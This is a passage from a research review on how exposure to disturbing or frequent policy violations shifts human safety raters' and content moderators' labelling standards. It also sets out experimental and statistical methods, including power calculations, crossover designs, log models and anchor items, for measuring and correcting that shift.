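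Wolfe expected the effect to wear off. In earlier work, people's criterion had lagged behind changes in prevalence by an amount that suggested they were relying on the last two or three dozen items. If so, the first block should have stopped affecting judgments by the middle of the second. Instead, the effect was as large in the second half of the second block as in the first half.

Wolfe found no sign that the shift shrank with the time between blocks, which ranged from minutes to days. The same pattern appeared, somewhat more weakly, in the 40% of pairs of blocks that were more than two hours apart. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact, such as the capital of Sweden, which people don't forget within the hour. The effect must fade eventually, but this study can't show when.

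The results from the blocks without feedback count against the contrast view. If people still compared new images with those in the previous block, they should have flagged fewer images after a block full of melanomas, and they did not. However, there was little contrast to carry over. In these blocks, the average criterion was 0.34 when melanomas were common and 0.31 when they were rare, a difference that could easily be chance. The same test might turn out differently with material that produces strong contrast.

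### Partial, delayed and weighted feedback

Raters rarely learn the right answer to everything they label, because companies need labels for items whose answers they don't already have. It is more realistic to check raters on a few items with known answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 290 people, who again looked for cancerous blood cells on the app that Wolfe used. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. The rest came without feedback, and 20% of those showed cancer.

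The researchers varied only the images with feedback, 20% of which showed cancer for some people and 50% for others. The 50% group flagged more of the images without feedback, missing fewer cancers and wrongly flagging more healthy cells. Cancer was also more common in their queue as a whole, at 30% instead of 20%. But if contrast were at work, that alone should have made them flag less, so feedback is the better explanation.

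The shift also appeared in the trained models. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancer and people answered yes or no, the combined labels of nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. Both missed fewer when half the feedback images showed cancer.

Combining labels by majority vote can even raise the miss rate. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. The miss rate rose as the researchers added voters, because a majority vote is more likely than a single rater to miss an item that most raters miss.

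Delayed feedback may teach people less about prevalence. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, criterion shifts were about 0.97 larger with feedback after every answer than with no feedback. A summary after each block made no detectable difference, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues also describe a mammography experiment in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too much. Telling raters in a weekly report that they let too much through might have the same effect.

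Rewards matter too, because mistakes are rarely equally bad. If missing a harmful item costs k times as much as flagging a benign one, the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

At a prevalence of 10%, the best criterion is 0 when k is 9, the same as in an evenly split queue where both errors are weighted equally. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, but rewarding targets unequally did not eliminate or reverse it. They point to an earlier scheme that worked better, in which people lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm and gained more for finding a target than for correctly reporting that there was none. A rater trained under a similar scheme might stay harsh after moving to a queue where misses matter less, but none of these studies tested a change of queue.

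### Learning without being told

Two recent studies conflict on whether people need feedback to learn how common a target is. Both used a standard laboratory task, finding a letter T among Ls. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared blocks in which 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. With feedback, 106 people missed more Ts when they were rare. Without feedback, 98 other people did not miss more Ts when they were rare, but they more often reported a T that wasn't there.

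Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people look for either a T or an O, both rare, and added extra displays that always contained a target. In most of the extra displays, the target was the same letter. People then found that letter more often in the ordinary displays too, even when they got no feedback on the extra ones.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets made that letter seem more common. A T is unmistakable once someone has seen it, so people can count Ts without help. The same might be true of beheading videos, since a moderator who sees thirty in a morning doesn't need anyone to confirm that violence is common in the queue. But clear targets don't guarantee that people will learn from them. Cox's participants could also recognise a T when they saw one, yet they did not become more reluctant when Ts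 were rare.

Other details of the letter experiments make them a poor guide to harsh labelling. Becker and colleagues found almost no false alarms, and eye tracking suggested that the extra displays changed where people looked, not how much evidence they needed. That could help a rater find one dangerous sentence in a long reply without making the rater suspicious of harmless ones. The benefit was also specific, since people got no better at finding one letter when every extra display contained the other. Likewise, a moderator who has learned to expect gore may be no quicker to flag a threat.

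People can also learn prevalence by being told. The students who missed half of the cancerous cells got no feedback during the main task, but they knew before each block how many to expect. Wolfe's participants did not have this information, so they had no obvious reason to drop what they had learned in the previous block. A rater who knows that the next queue is mostly harmless has such a reason and might adjust much faster.

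### What to expect in a safety queue

If raters behave like Wolfe's participants, a queue with many policy violations and instant right-or-wrong feedback should make them harsher in the next queue. A similar queue without feedback should cause little or no shift. In Anthropic's early red-teaming project, workers decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, so they had no correct answers to learn from. On this account, a vile dialogue would not by itself have made them harsher on the next one.

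The table compares a rater who has just left a disturbing queue with one coming from a calm queue, on the assumption that many of the disturbing items broke the policy.

| Main influence | At first | Much later, or the next day | Does it need feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | More lenient | No difference | No, and feedback may override it |
| Leftover feeling | Harsher | No difference | No |
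| Learned prevalence | Harsher | Still harsher | Usually |
| Ordinary order effects | Little difference | No difference | No |

How long the shift lasts helps distinguish a leftover feeling from a learned expectation. A shift toward harsher ratings that disappears over lunch could be disgust, while one that is still there the next morning looks more like learning, unless the rater was still upset by the material.

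This inference comes from an experiment with pictures of moles, which tested learned prevalence, not distress. Few people find moles upsetting, so the experiment can't show how a disturbing queue affects a rater's feelings, or whether those feelings would add to the shift. Wolfe's two blocks also used the same task and the same kind of image, and he leaves open whether the effect would carry over to different images or a different task, as when a rater goes from videos of violence to a chatbot's answers about gardening. Whether a mole is a melanoma is a medical fact, but the "right" answer for a borderline prompt depends on someone's reading of a policy, so feedback may teach raters what the policy means as well as how often people break it.

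The size of the change matters too. Wolfe points out that some prevalence between his low and high blocks must cause no shift, but nobody knows what it is. It could differ between violence and spam.

Prevalence also depends on how many items break the rules, so an unpleasant queue can have low prevalence. A queue of surgical photographs, for example, could be hard to look at even if the policy allowed nearly all of them. Raters who got feedback there would learn that flags are usually wrong and should become more lenient in the next queue, although leftover disgust would push them to be harsher. A queue that is half spam, with feedback, should make raters harsher without upsetting them. Comparing the effects of the two queues would show whether the carryover comes from emotion or from what raters learned about prevalence.

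## Whether months of exposure change judgment as well as feeling

In Wolfe's experiment, people carried a shifted standard from one block of images to the next over gaps of minutes to days. But the 160 moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed had spent an average of almost 21 months in the role. Over that time, a rater's standard could shift so slowly that comparing one day's labels with the next day's would not show the change.

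Most research on long exposure concerns how moderators feel. A person's feelings can change a great deal while their decisions stay the same, so it doesn't follow that numb moderators will be lenient in their labels or anxious ones harsh.

### Numbness, alertness and standards

Desensitization is a weaker emotional response to a kind of material after repeated exposure. Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, describe such a change, in which people exposed to hate speech become less able to understand others' pain. A moderator who no longer feels sick at a beheading video may still remove it every time, because the policy forbids it. But if raters use their feelings as evidence, as Schwarz and Clore think people often do, desensitization also changes their judgment, and someone who recognises cruelty by feeling disgust will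 flag less as the disgust weakens.

Long exposure can also make people more alert to danger, a state psychologists call hypervigilance when it becomes constant. An alert rater may catch a coded threat that a colleague misses, which would raise d′. The same rater may also see threats in ordinary questions, which would lower c. Both changes would reduce missed harm, so a team that checks only for misses could not tell them apart.

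Finally, a rater may feel and notice as much as before but use a different threshold for what is acceptable, for example after deciding that insults are normal online. One person could change in all of these ways at once, becoming numb to gore, jumpy about strangers who message children, and relaxed about swearing.

| Change over months | Likely effect on labels | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
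| Weaker emotional response | Fewer flags, if the rater judges by feeling | Record reactions to the material |
| Heightened alertness | More flags on harmful items, perhaps on benign ones too | Compare d′ and c early and late |
| Changed standard | More or fewer flags, mainly on borderline items | Have the rater label the same items early and late |

### What the studies of moderators measured

Recent studies of moderators' well-being did not measure their decisions. Spence and DeMarco found that 24.4% of their moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress and 28.8% had low well-being. Those who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which can develop from witnessing others' suffering, followed the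 same pattern.

In the survey, moderators reported how often they saw content that they personally found distressing. A desensitized moderator would find less of it distressing and so report less exposure, even if their queue was as disturbing as everyone else's. Desensitized moderators could therefore have ended up in the low-exposure group, where their low distress would have made the link between exposure and distress look stronger than it was.

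One part of the trauma scale comes closer to judgment, because it measures whether moderators think most people are untrustworthy. A rater who had come to believe this might be suspicious of someone asking how to kill wasps. But a researcher cannot tell from a rater's general view of people how that rater would label a particular question.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys of 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that offered them a resilience programme during paid time. The moderators had been in the job for about 2 months at the first survey and 8 months at the second. Only 131 of them completed a third, at almost 14 months.

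Secondary traumatic stress averaged 21.1, then 21.5, then 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose and satisfaction from helping people fell, but neither changed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The stress scale includes a question about feeling "on edge", so the flat average is weak evidence that alertness did not grow.

The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the programme kept stress down or stress would have stayed flat without it. The average may also have stayed flat because distressed moderators left. The published averages imply that the 180 people without a third survey started with an average stress score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who completed one. That gap could be chance, and some of the 180 had joined too recently to have a third survey, but we would expect such a gap if the most distressed people tended to leave first.

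Savio and colleagues could not group the moderators by the severity of their material because the queues were too mixed. Teams that handled mostly graphic content also saw benign and ambiguous items, and teams with milder queues sometimes saw terrible content. This mixing would be useful for a study of carryover, since all these moderators must have judged benign items throughout. If the company or its clients kept those decisions, they could check whether the same people labelled similar items differently after a year.

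Researchers have studied red-teamers less. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, though they collected no data of their own. They argue that playing the villain is itself a burden, as when a tester adopts a white supremacist's outlook to see whether a model will write racist material. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect people much. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. These signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text.

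If hypervigilance affects labels, it should make red-teamers judge prompts more harshly. But the people who reported hypervigilance were describing their lives in general. A red-teamer who sleeps badly and double-checks the locks at night may still label harmless prompts correctly.

### Who takes the job and who stays

Adding a labelling test to one of these surveys would not be enough to show whether exposure changes judgment, because stricter and more lenient moderators may quit at different rates. Suppose that a company hires 100 moderators, half of whom flag 60% of borderline items and half 40%, for an average of 50%, and that the work changes nobody's standard. Over a year, 30 of the stricter moderators quit because the material upsets them, and so do 10 of the more lenient ones. The 60 who remain flag an average of 46.7%. A researcher who compared them with a similar new intake would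 find that the moderators with a year of exposure label more leniently.

Departures can also hide a real change. If the work had raised the flagging rate of everyone who stayed by 3.3 percentage points, the veterans and the newcomers would have flagged at the same rate.

TaskUs moderators probably also differ from the public before they see their first video, because the company gives applicants a psychological test designed partly to identify people at risk of being harmed by the work. Comparing these moderators with ordinary internet users would mix the effects of that selection with the effects of the job.

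Following the same people removes much of the problem. The 60 moderators who stayed in the example would have flagged 46.7% of borderline items at the start as well, so a researcher who tested them twice would correctly find no change. The researcher would still miss anyone who quit because their judgment was changing. The policy may also change over the year, so the researcher would have to ask moderators to apply the original rules in the second test.

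### How offensive hate speech seems

Other researchers have measured judgment, but mostly in social media users rather than moderators. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two Polish surveys and one experiment. In the first survey, 1,007 adults said how often they came across hate speech against Muslims or gay people. They then rated how offensive they found six abusive statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they would accept members of these groups as co-workers, neighbours or relatives. People who reported more exposure found the statements less offensive, and people who found them less offensive were more prejudiced. The other survey, which asked 682 people aged 16 to 18 about refugees, had similar results. The pattern was strongest in this younger group, according to *How Verbal Aggression Transforms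 Into Prejudice*, a summary by ISRA, a society for research on aggression.

Soral and colleagues call the change a loss of sensitivity. Every statement was hateful, however, so the ratings can't show a fall in d′, the ability to tell hateful statements from harmless ones. A lower rating is closer to a lenient shift in c. It also mixes feeling with judgment, because someone who answers "3 out of 7" may mean that the statement hardly bothers them or that they find it acceptable.

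Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* points out that prejudice could explain both the survey respondents' exposure to hate speech and their mild ratings, since people who are already prejudiced may have friends who post more of it. The experiment was meant to rule this out. About 75 students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to assess the design. For half of them, one of the five comments on each page was hate speech. All the students then rated 15 statements disparaging various groups. Those who had read the hateful comments found the statements less offensive and expressed more prejudice.

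Five comments are too few to represent months of exposure. The experiment is better evidence about short-term carryover, and it favours the contrast view, because abusive statements seemed milder after other abusive statements, whereas leftover anger should have made them seem more severe. However, an experiment with fewer than 40 students in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.65 standard deviations or more. Significant results from studies this small also tend to exaggerate the true effect. In addition, the students did not rate any benign statements.

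Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, asked 1,060 Polish adults where they got their news and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Frequent social media users considered anti-Muslim hate speech more normal than people who relied on traditional media did. This finding concerns standards more than feelings, since people can consider something normal and still dislike it. But it compares people who chose different news sources, and it does not show that anyone's view changed during the six months.

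An Austrian survey found that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of abuse. Rinat Meerson, Kevin Koban and Jörg Matthes questioned people aged 16 and over in two waves about two months apart in 2023, distinguishing incivility (such as vulgar language) from intolerance (discriminatory statements) and threats. Alina Vianne Barr summarises the work in an article for the University of Vienna.

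| What people reported | How it related to more frequent exposure |
|---|---|
| How common they thought digital hate was | No effect |
| Replying to or messaging the people responsible | More often, for all three kinds |
| Support for moderating incivility | Lower |
| Support for moderating intolerance and threats | Stayed high |

Support for moderation is the closest of these to a labelling standard. It fell only for the mildest kind of abuse, where borderline items are likely to be. If raters changed in the same way, months of exposure would make them let through more insults but no more death threats. The increase in replies does not contradict this, because replying to an abusive post shows that someone wants to respond, not that they are more willing to have it removed. Reporting a post is more like flagging, and people reported posts mainly when they thought the hate was especially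 severe.

In *PLURIHARMS*, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that raters who had experienced online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, as did frequent users of social media. But 10 rater characteristics, including education, gender and politics, together explained only about 2% of the variation, so knowing that a rater had seen a lot of abuse would hardly help predict how that person would rate a given prompt.

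The link could also arise without any effect of exposure. Raters who were not straight reported more experience of toxicity, and people who often face abuse may see more harm in a prompt for reasons unrelated to how much abuse they have read. People who are quick to see harm may also remember more of what they read as toxic, and so report more experience of it. That would raise the correlation in the Polish surveys too, but they found the reverse, so the loss of sensitivity there may be larger than it looks.

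Differences between the tasks might also reconcile the results. The Polish participants rated existing insults. Li and colleagues asked how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to give a helpful and accurate answer to a request, so their raters had to imagine consequences. A person could be tired of insults and still have learned from years online what people do with a stranger's home address. In that case, exposure would have mainly affected the Polish participants' feelings and the other raters' alertness. No study has given the same people both tasks.

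### Hearing about the same wrongdoing again

The surveys cover long periods, but the people in them chose their own exposure. The Polish experiment controlled exposure only briefly. Pillai, Fazio and Effron controlled it for 15 days in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. They texted 607 Americans five headlines a day, and people replied with how interesting they found each one. Some of the headlines described invented corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and came back as many as 15 times. On day 16, people rated eight of the repeated misdeeds and eight new ones from 0 to 100 for how unethical they were.

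The repeated misdeeds received an average rating of 79.4, and the new ones 80.9. Because the researchers rotated the headlines between groups, the 1.5-point gap can't come from the misdeeds themselves. It is smaller than the 2.3-point average in earlier laboratory studies, in which people gave their ratings within minutes. Most of the repeated headlines had last appeared the day before, so the effect can last at least overnight. In a safety queue, a shift this small would matter mainly for borderline items.

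More repetitions made people more lenient, but each further repetition had a smaller effect (Vanderbilt University, 2023). If the same is true of moderators, most of the change would happen early, and a study that began with people already three months into the job would miss much of it. Savio and colleagues took their first measurement at about two months.

Effron (2022) ran seven experiments with 3,301 people for *The Moral Repetition Effect*. He found that reading about the same wrong again provoked weaker negative feelings, and that people with weaker feelings judged it less harshly. The effect disappeared when he told people to base their judgments on reason and not emotion. That is encouraging for safety labelling, where raters are supposed to apply a policy. A rater who no longer feels angry about a kind of abuse could still label it correctly, as long as the policy is clear enough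 to decide the case. Raters who have to decide for themselves what counts as harmful, as Anthropic's early red-teamers did, have less guidance to rely on if their feelings weaken.

All these experiments repeated the *same* description. Moderators do see the same viral video many times, and red-teamers see a model give nearly the same harmful answer again and again. But a new threat is not a repeat of an old one, and a new benign question is even less of one. The experiments did not test whether reading a hundred different descriptions of cruelty would dull someone's judgment of the next one.

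### Headlines that moderators had already seen

Only one of these lines of research tested professional moderators' judgments in an experiment, and it tested judgments of truth rather than harm. Former moderators had told the news site The Verge that the material they reviewed gradually made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust or disbelieve that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. A plausible explanation is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before.

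Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, with 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their working day. Each moderator first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

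The moderators judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a relative increase of 7.1% but only 3.2 percentage points. Repetition made true and false headlines more believable by similar amounts, so the moderators became readier to accept claims in general without clearly getting worse at telling true from false. In signal detection terms, the criterion changed by about 0.08. This is close to Landy and Goodwin's estimate of 0.11 for disgust, although headlines about a virus are unlikely to have disgusted anyone, so familiarity alone can evidently change professionals' judgments by about as much.

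Raters in a misinformation queue would become more lenient, because they are less likely to flag a false claim that they find more believable. The experiment took place in a single session, so it supports the mechanism that the former moderators' stories suggest but doesn't show that months of work produce the same result. Lin and colleagues note that the effect can compound over several exposures. The texting experiment suggests that it also levels off, since belief in the headlines rose sharply after the first few views and then hardly changed.

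The effect disappeared when moderators rated the headlines for accuracy the first time they saw them. In a second experiment, 239 other moderators first rated headlines for either interest or accuracy. Those who rated interest first later judged the repeated false headlines 0.09 points more accurate than new false ones on a 6-point scale. Rating accuracy first reduced that difference by 0.15 points. The estimate of this reduction is imprecise, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28, but surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines gave almost the same figures.

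Lin and colleagues attribute the protection to an accuracy mindset. A simpler explanation is that people remembered their first answer and gave it again. They had formed that answer before any repetition, so sticking to it would remove the effect whatever their mindset. The difference matters for moderators because a mindset might protect them all day, including on claims they only glance at, whereas remembering an answer would protect them only on items they have already judged.

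Warning people seems to do little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* compared experiments that told participants some statements might be false with experiments that did not. The illusory truth effect was 0.34 when participants were warned before first seeing the statements and 0.44 when they were not, which is not a significant difference. A warning before the final ratings made no difference. Moderators hardly need such a warning, since they already know that much of what they see is false.

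Safety raters usually judge an item the first time they see it, which should give them some of the protection that Lin and colleagues found, at least for the quality they are judging. Red-teamers may have less, because their attention is on something else. Someone trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon is watching for whether it complies, and may read several false claims without considering whether they are true.

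## How to measure the shift and correct for it

The missing experiment would control what working raters see and then record how they label harmless items. It would need several hundred raters.

### Three blocks and one set of test items

A team would recruit people who already do safety labelling and randomly assign each to one of three blocks of work. The first has disturbing items that break the policy, such as graphic threats. The second has neutral items, such as recipes and homework questions. The third has items that break the policy but aren't upsetting, such as spam. Everyone then labels the same test items, mostly benign and some borderline, in a different random order for each rater.

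The spam block separates the effect of distress from that of learned prevalence. The table gives the expected change compared with the neutral block.

| Main influence | After the disturbing block | After the spam block |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | More lenient | Little change, since spam is not severe |
| Leftover feeling | Harsher | No change |
| Learned prevalence | Harsher | Harsher |
| Ordinary order effects | Little change | Little change |

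Annotators' sense of how common violations are usually depends on feedback, so the team should give the same feedback in all three blocks, or none. Adding a fourth block with surgical photographs would test the effect of distress without violations.

The disturbing and neutral blocks have to match in length and effort. If the disturbing block took an hour and the neutral one half an hour, tiredness could explain any difference. Spam takes less effort because people recognise it at a glance, so a neutral block of spam would need scams subtle enough to take some reading.

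The team also needs some harmful items in the test to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). These can be non-graphic, such as requests for fake product reviews, to avoid disturbing the neutral group partway through.

Before random assignment, everyone should agree to see disturbing material, including those who will end up reading recipes. If only one group were warned, only that group would have a reason to discount its feelings. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, describe reasonable safeguards from a study of hate speech labelling. They warned people before and after recruitment, let them leave at any time with pay for completed work, and kept each round under 30 minutes.

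Some annotators will stop early, probably the most upset ones, and losing their labels would make the disturbing block's effect look smaller than it is. The team should invite them to label the test items anyway, and count them in the group they started in.

### How many raters it takes

Suppose that raters flag 10% of benign test items after the neutral block and 12% after the disturbing one. A fall of about 0.11 in the criterion would produce this change, and 0.11 is also Landy and Goodwin's estimate for the effect of disgust. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

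n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The answer is about 3,800.

But judgments by the same person are not independent, because some raters flag more than others. If each rater judges m items, the number of judgments has to grow by a factor of

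1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between raters. With 40 benign items per rater and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 2.95. The team then needs about 11,300 judgments per group, which takes 283 raters per group and 849 in total for the three groups. That is more than twice as many people as Anthropic recruited for its early red-teaming project.

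The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. At 0.10, each group would need 470 raters instead of 283. At 0.05, giving each rater 80 items instead of 40 would only reduce the number from 283 to 237.

Having each rater label 40 similar items before the block would help more. If the ICC is 0.05, a rater's averages on two sets of 40 items should correlate at about 0.68. Adjusting for the first average would then reduce the number of raters needed to roughly 153 per group.

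Detecting a shift also takes fewer judgments with borderline items. On the log-odds scale that logistic models use, the move from 10% to 12% is a shift of 0.2. The same shift would move an evenly disputed item from 50% to 55%. Detecting that change would take about 1,600 independent judgments per group.

A brief shift is easy to miss when averaged over many items. Suppose the disturbing block initially raises the flag rate by 4 percentage points, and the effect halves every five items. Over 40 items, the increase averages less than 0.8 points, and an experiment with 283 raters per group would have only about a 19% chance of detecting it. Analyzing only each rater's first ten items would use a quarter of the data but raise that chance to about 63%. Researchers should commit to this comparison in advance, because if they try several stretches of items afterwards, they are likely to find a difference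 somewhere by chance.

### Testing each rater twice

In a crossover trial, each person receives both treatments in different sessions. Half the raters would do the disturbing block on Monday and the neutral one on Tuesday, and the other half would do the reverse, with a different set of test items each day. Comparing each rater with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between raters.

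*Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) shows that, in a simple case with no carryover from the first session, a crossover trial needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups, where ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two sessions. With ρ at 0.68, about 91 raters could replace the 566 in the disturbing and neutral groups.

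Monday's block may still affect Tuesday's labels. Statisticians also call this carryover, but "residue" avoids confusion with the shift the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose the disturbing block adds 2 points on the day and leaves 1 point of residue the next day.

| Order of blocks | Flag rate on Monday | Flag rate on Tuesday | Disturbing minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing, then neutral | 12% | 11% | 1 point |
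| Neutral, then disturbing | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

The trial's average difference is 1.5 points, which understates the true effect. If raters instead became 1 point more lenient the day after a disturbing block, the estimate would be 2.5 points.

Medical researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, for the first treatment to leave the body. This can be unethical. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV-prevention trial of a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill, in which researchers could not leave young women unprotected between the two. A few days without disturbing content would not harm raters, but might not be enough to remove the carryover. Shi and Ye point out that a washout may not remove changes in behaviour, such as a participant getting used to the convenience of the ring and then neglecting the pill. Similarly, a rater who has learned to recognise a coded threat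 will still recognise it after a break.

Another option is an analytic washout, which *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* describes as disregarding the first results after each switch. It would work badly here because contrast and leftover disgust should be strongest in those results.

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure in which researchers test for carryover before choosing the analysis. They first compare people's totals across both sessions between the two order groups. If the totals differ significantly, they discard the second session and compare the groups on the first session alone. Otherwise, they use all the data.

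The pretest for carryover has little power because it compares different people, so Grizzle recommended a looser significance level of 10% (Koner, 2024, *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*). Even at that level, a pretest with 91 raters would detect a 1-point carryover effect only about 12% of the time, and it would give a false positive 10% of the time when there was no carryover.

Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure also produces false positives. Suppose the naturally harsher raters happen to land in the group that starts with the disturbing block. Their totals are higher, so the pretest suggests residue. The researchers then fall back on Monday's data, where the same split looks like an effect of the disturbing block. With 91 raters and no real effects, the procedure would report a shift about 9% of the time, while the researchers would believe their error rate was 5%.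 Among trials where the pretest gave a false alarm, the procedure would report a shift about 42% of the time.

Passing the pretest doesn't prove that there is no carryover. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) reports Freeman's finding that the resulting confidence intervals could contain the true value far less often than they should. People kept using the procedure, and Senn (2022) was still arguing against it in *Viewpoint* more than 30 years after Freeman's finding.

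A better solution is to add two groups that each do the same kind of block twice, as *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) recommends for tests on websites. Researchers can then compare the second-block ratings of people who did disturbing work first with those of people who did neutral work first. Both groups do the second, neutral block on the same day, so any difference beyond chance is carryover from the first block. The extra groups make the trial less efficient, but researchers no longer have to guess how long a washout should be.

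For labelling, the choice between a crossover and separate groups depends on whether annotators get right-or-wrong feedback. Without feedback, a crossover with a day or more between sessions is probably safe, since neither contrast nor a passing feeling should last overnight. With feedback, Wolfe's results suggest that carryover could last for days, so separate groups would be safer. In either case, researchers should choose the analysis before they see the data.

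### What existing logs can show

Moderation companies already have records of millions of decisions in order. An analyst could fit a mixed-effects logistic model to them:

log-odds(flag) = β₀ + rater + item + β₁ × position + β₂ × recent severity + β₃ × previous flag

The rater term captures how readily that person flags in general, and the item term how often people flag that item. "Mixed-effects" means that the model treats these terms as draws from a common distribution, which stops it from reading too much into a rater with only a few labels. Position is how far into the shift the item came. The previous flag is 1 if the rater flagged the last item and 0 otherwise. Recent severity is a running total that gives older items less weight:

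recent severity = s₁ + δs₂ + δ²s₃ + …

Here s₁ is the severity of the previous item, s₂ is the severity of the item before that, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.8, an item's influence halves about every three items. Koner describes the same kind of fading in product surveys. A product that someone intensely dislikes can lower their rating of the next one, and the effect diminishes as they rate more products.

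| Coefficient | Contrast | Leftover feeling | Ordinary order effects and fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁, position | No prediction | No prediction | Negative, if tired raters flag less |
| β₂, recent severity | Negative | Positive | Close to zero |
| β₃, previous flag | No prediction | No prediction | Negative for the gambler's fallacy, positive for a habit of repeating answers |

Unlike the simpler regression by Mathur and colleagues, this model has separate terms for recent items and the previous answer, but β₂ can still mislead. If contrast makes raters more lenient and disgust makes them harsher, the two effects could cancel out and leave β₂ near zero. Two running totals, one that fades within a few items and another that fades over an hour, might separate them. To look for learned prevalence, the analyst would add a count of recent violations that includes spam.

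The model also needs a term for the session. In the study of "rather than" by Zamaraeva and colleagues, the second annotator's rate of annoyance jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% of the 2026 examples between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. A model with only a term for position would have represented the jump as a gradual drift.

The severity scores have to come from people other than the rater being analyzed. If the analyst used the rater's own scores, a rater having a harsh day would score both the previous item and the current one as severe, and β₂ would be positive even without carryover. The other raters should also have seen the items in different orders, because otherwise their scores could contain the same carryover.

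Even with good severity scores, the way companies route items to raters can create a false shift. Suppose people flag 20% of benign questions about killing or poison and 10% of other benign questions, whatever came before. If software sends related items to the same rater, half of the benign questions after a disturbing item might be about killing or poison. Raters would then flag 15% of the benign questions after disturbing items and perhaps 10% elsewhere, and the analyst would mistake the difference for a shift toward harsher judgments. The item term corrects this only for items that several people labelled after seeing different earlier items.

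Companies also choose which raters see which items. A supervisor may give the most disturbing queue to the calmest raters, and raters who feel upset may ask for a break or switch tasks, as Anthropic's red-teamers could. The raters who continue after a run of disturbing items are then the ones it affected least.

One check is to add the severity of the *next* few items to the model. A rater can't have reacted to items they haven't seen yet, so if the severity of those items appears to predict the current label, the cause is probably routing or something like it. Passing this check is encouraging but doesn't prove that the assignment was as good as random.

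### Watching for drift with anchor items

An anchor item is an item with a recorded earlier label that the team puts back in the queue unannounced to check whether the rater's standard has shifted. Zamaraeva and colleagues hid anchors among later items under new identifiers. In *IMPACTeen*, a dataset about social pressure on teenagers (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), each annotator labeled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the same 30 again without access to the earlier answers. Scattering the repeats, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did, is better for detecting carryover because the anchors then follow many different items.

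Annotators change some of their labels even when nothing has shifted their standard. In the hate speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 22 annotators relabelled the same texts after two to eight weeks, half of them in a different language. They gave the same label as before 74.5% of the time, and individuals ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Changing the language did not make them less consistent. The majority label stayed the same 88.4% of the time.

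The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If a rater changes 20 of 80 anchors, ten each way, that is ordinary inconsistency, but 18 towards "harmful" and two away from it suggests a shift towards harsher ratings. A few changes are weak evidence, because it takes at least six, all in the same direction, to reach the usual significance level. For example, Zamaraeva and colleagues' first annotator changed three repeats to "annoying" and four from it, and the second changed two to it and none from it.

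A control chart helps a team decide when to worry. Factories use such charts to plot a measurement every day and investigate when it crosses set limits. For a flag rate, the usual limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the normal rate and n is the day's number of anchor judgments. Suppose the anchors are borderline items that people normally flag half the time. For one rater with 20 anchors a day, the limits are about 16% and 84%, which is too wide to be useful. For a team of 50 such raters, they are 45.3% and 54.7%.

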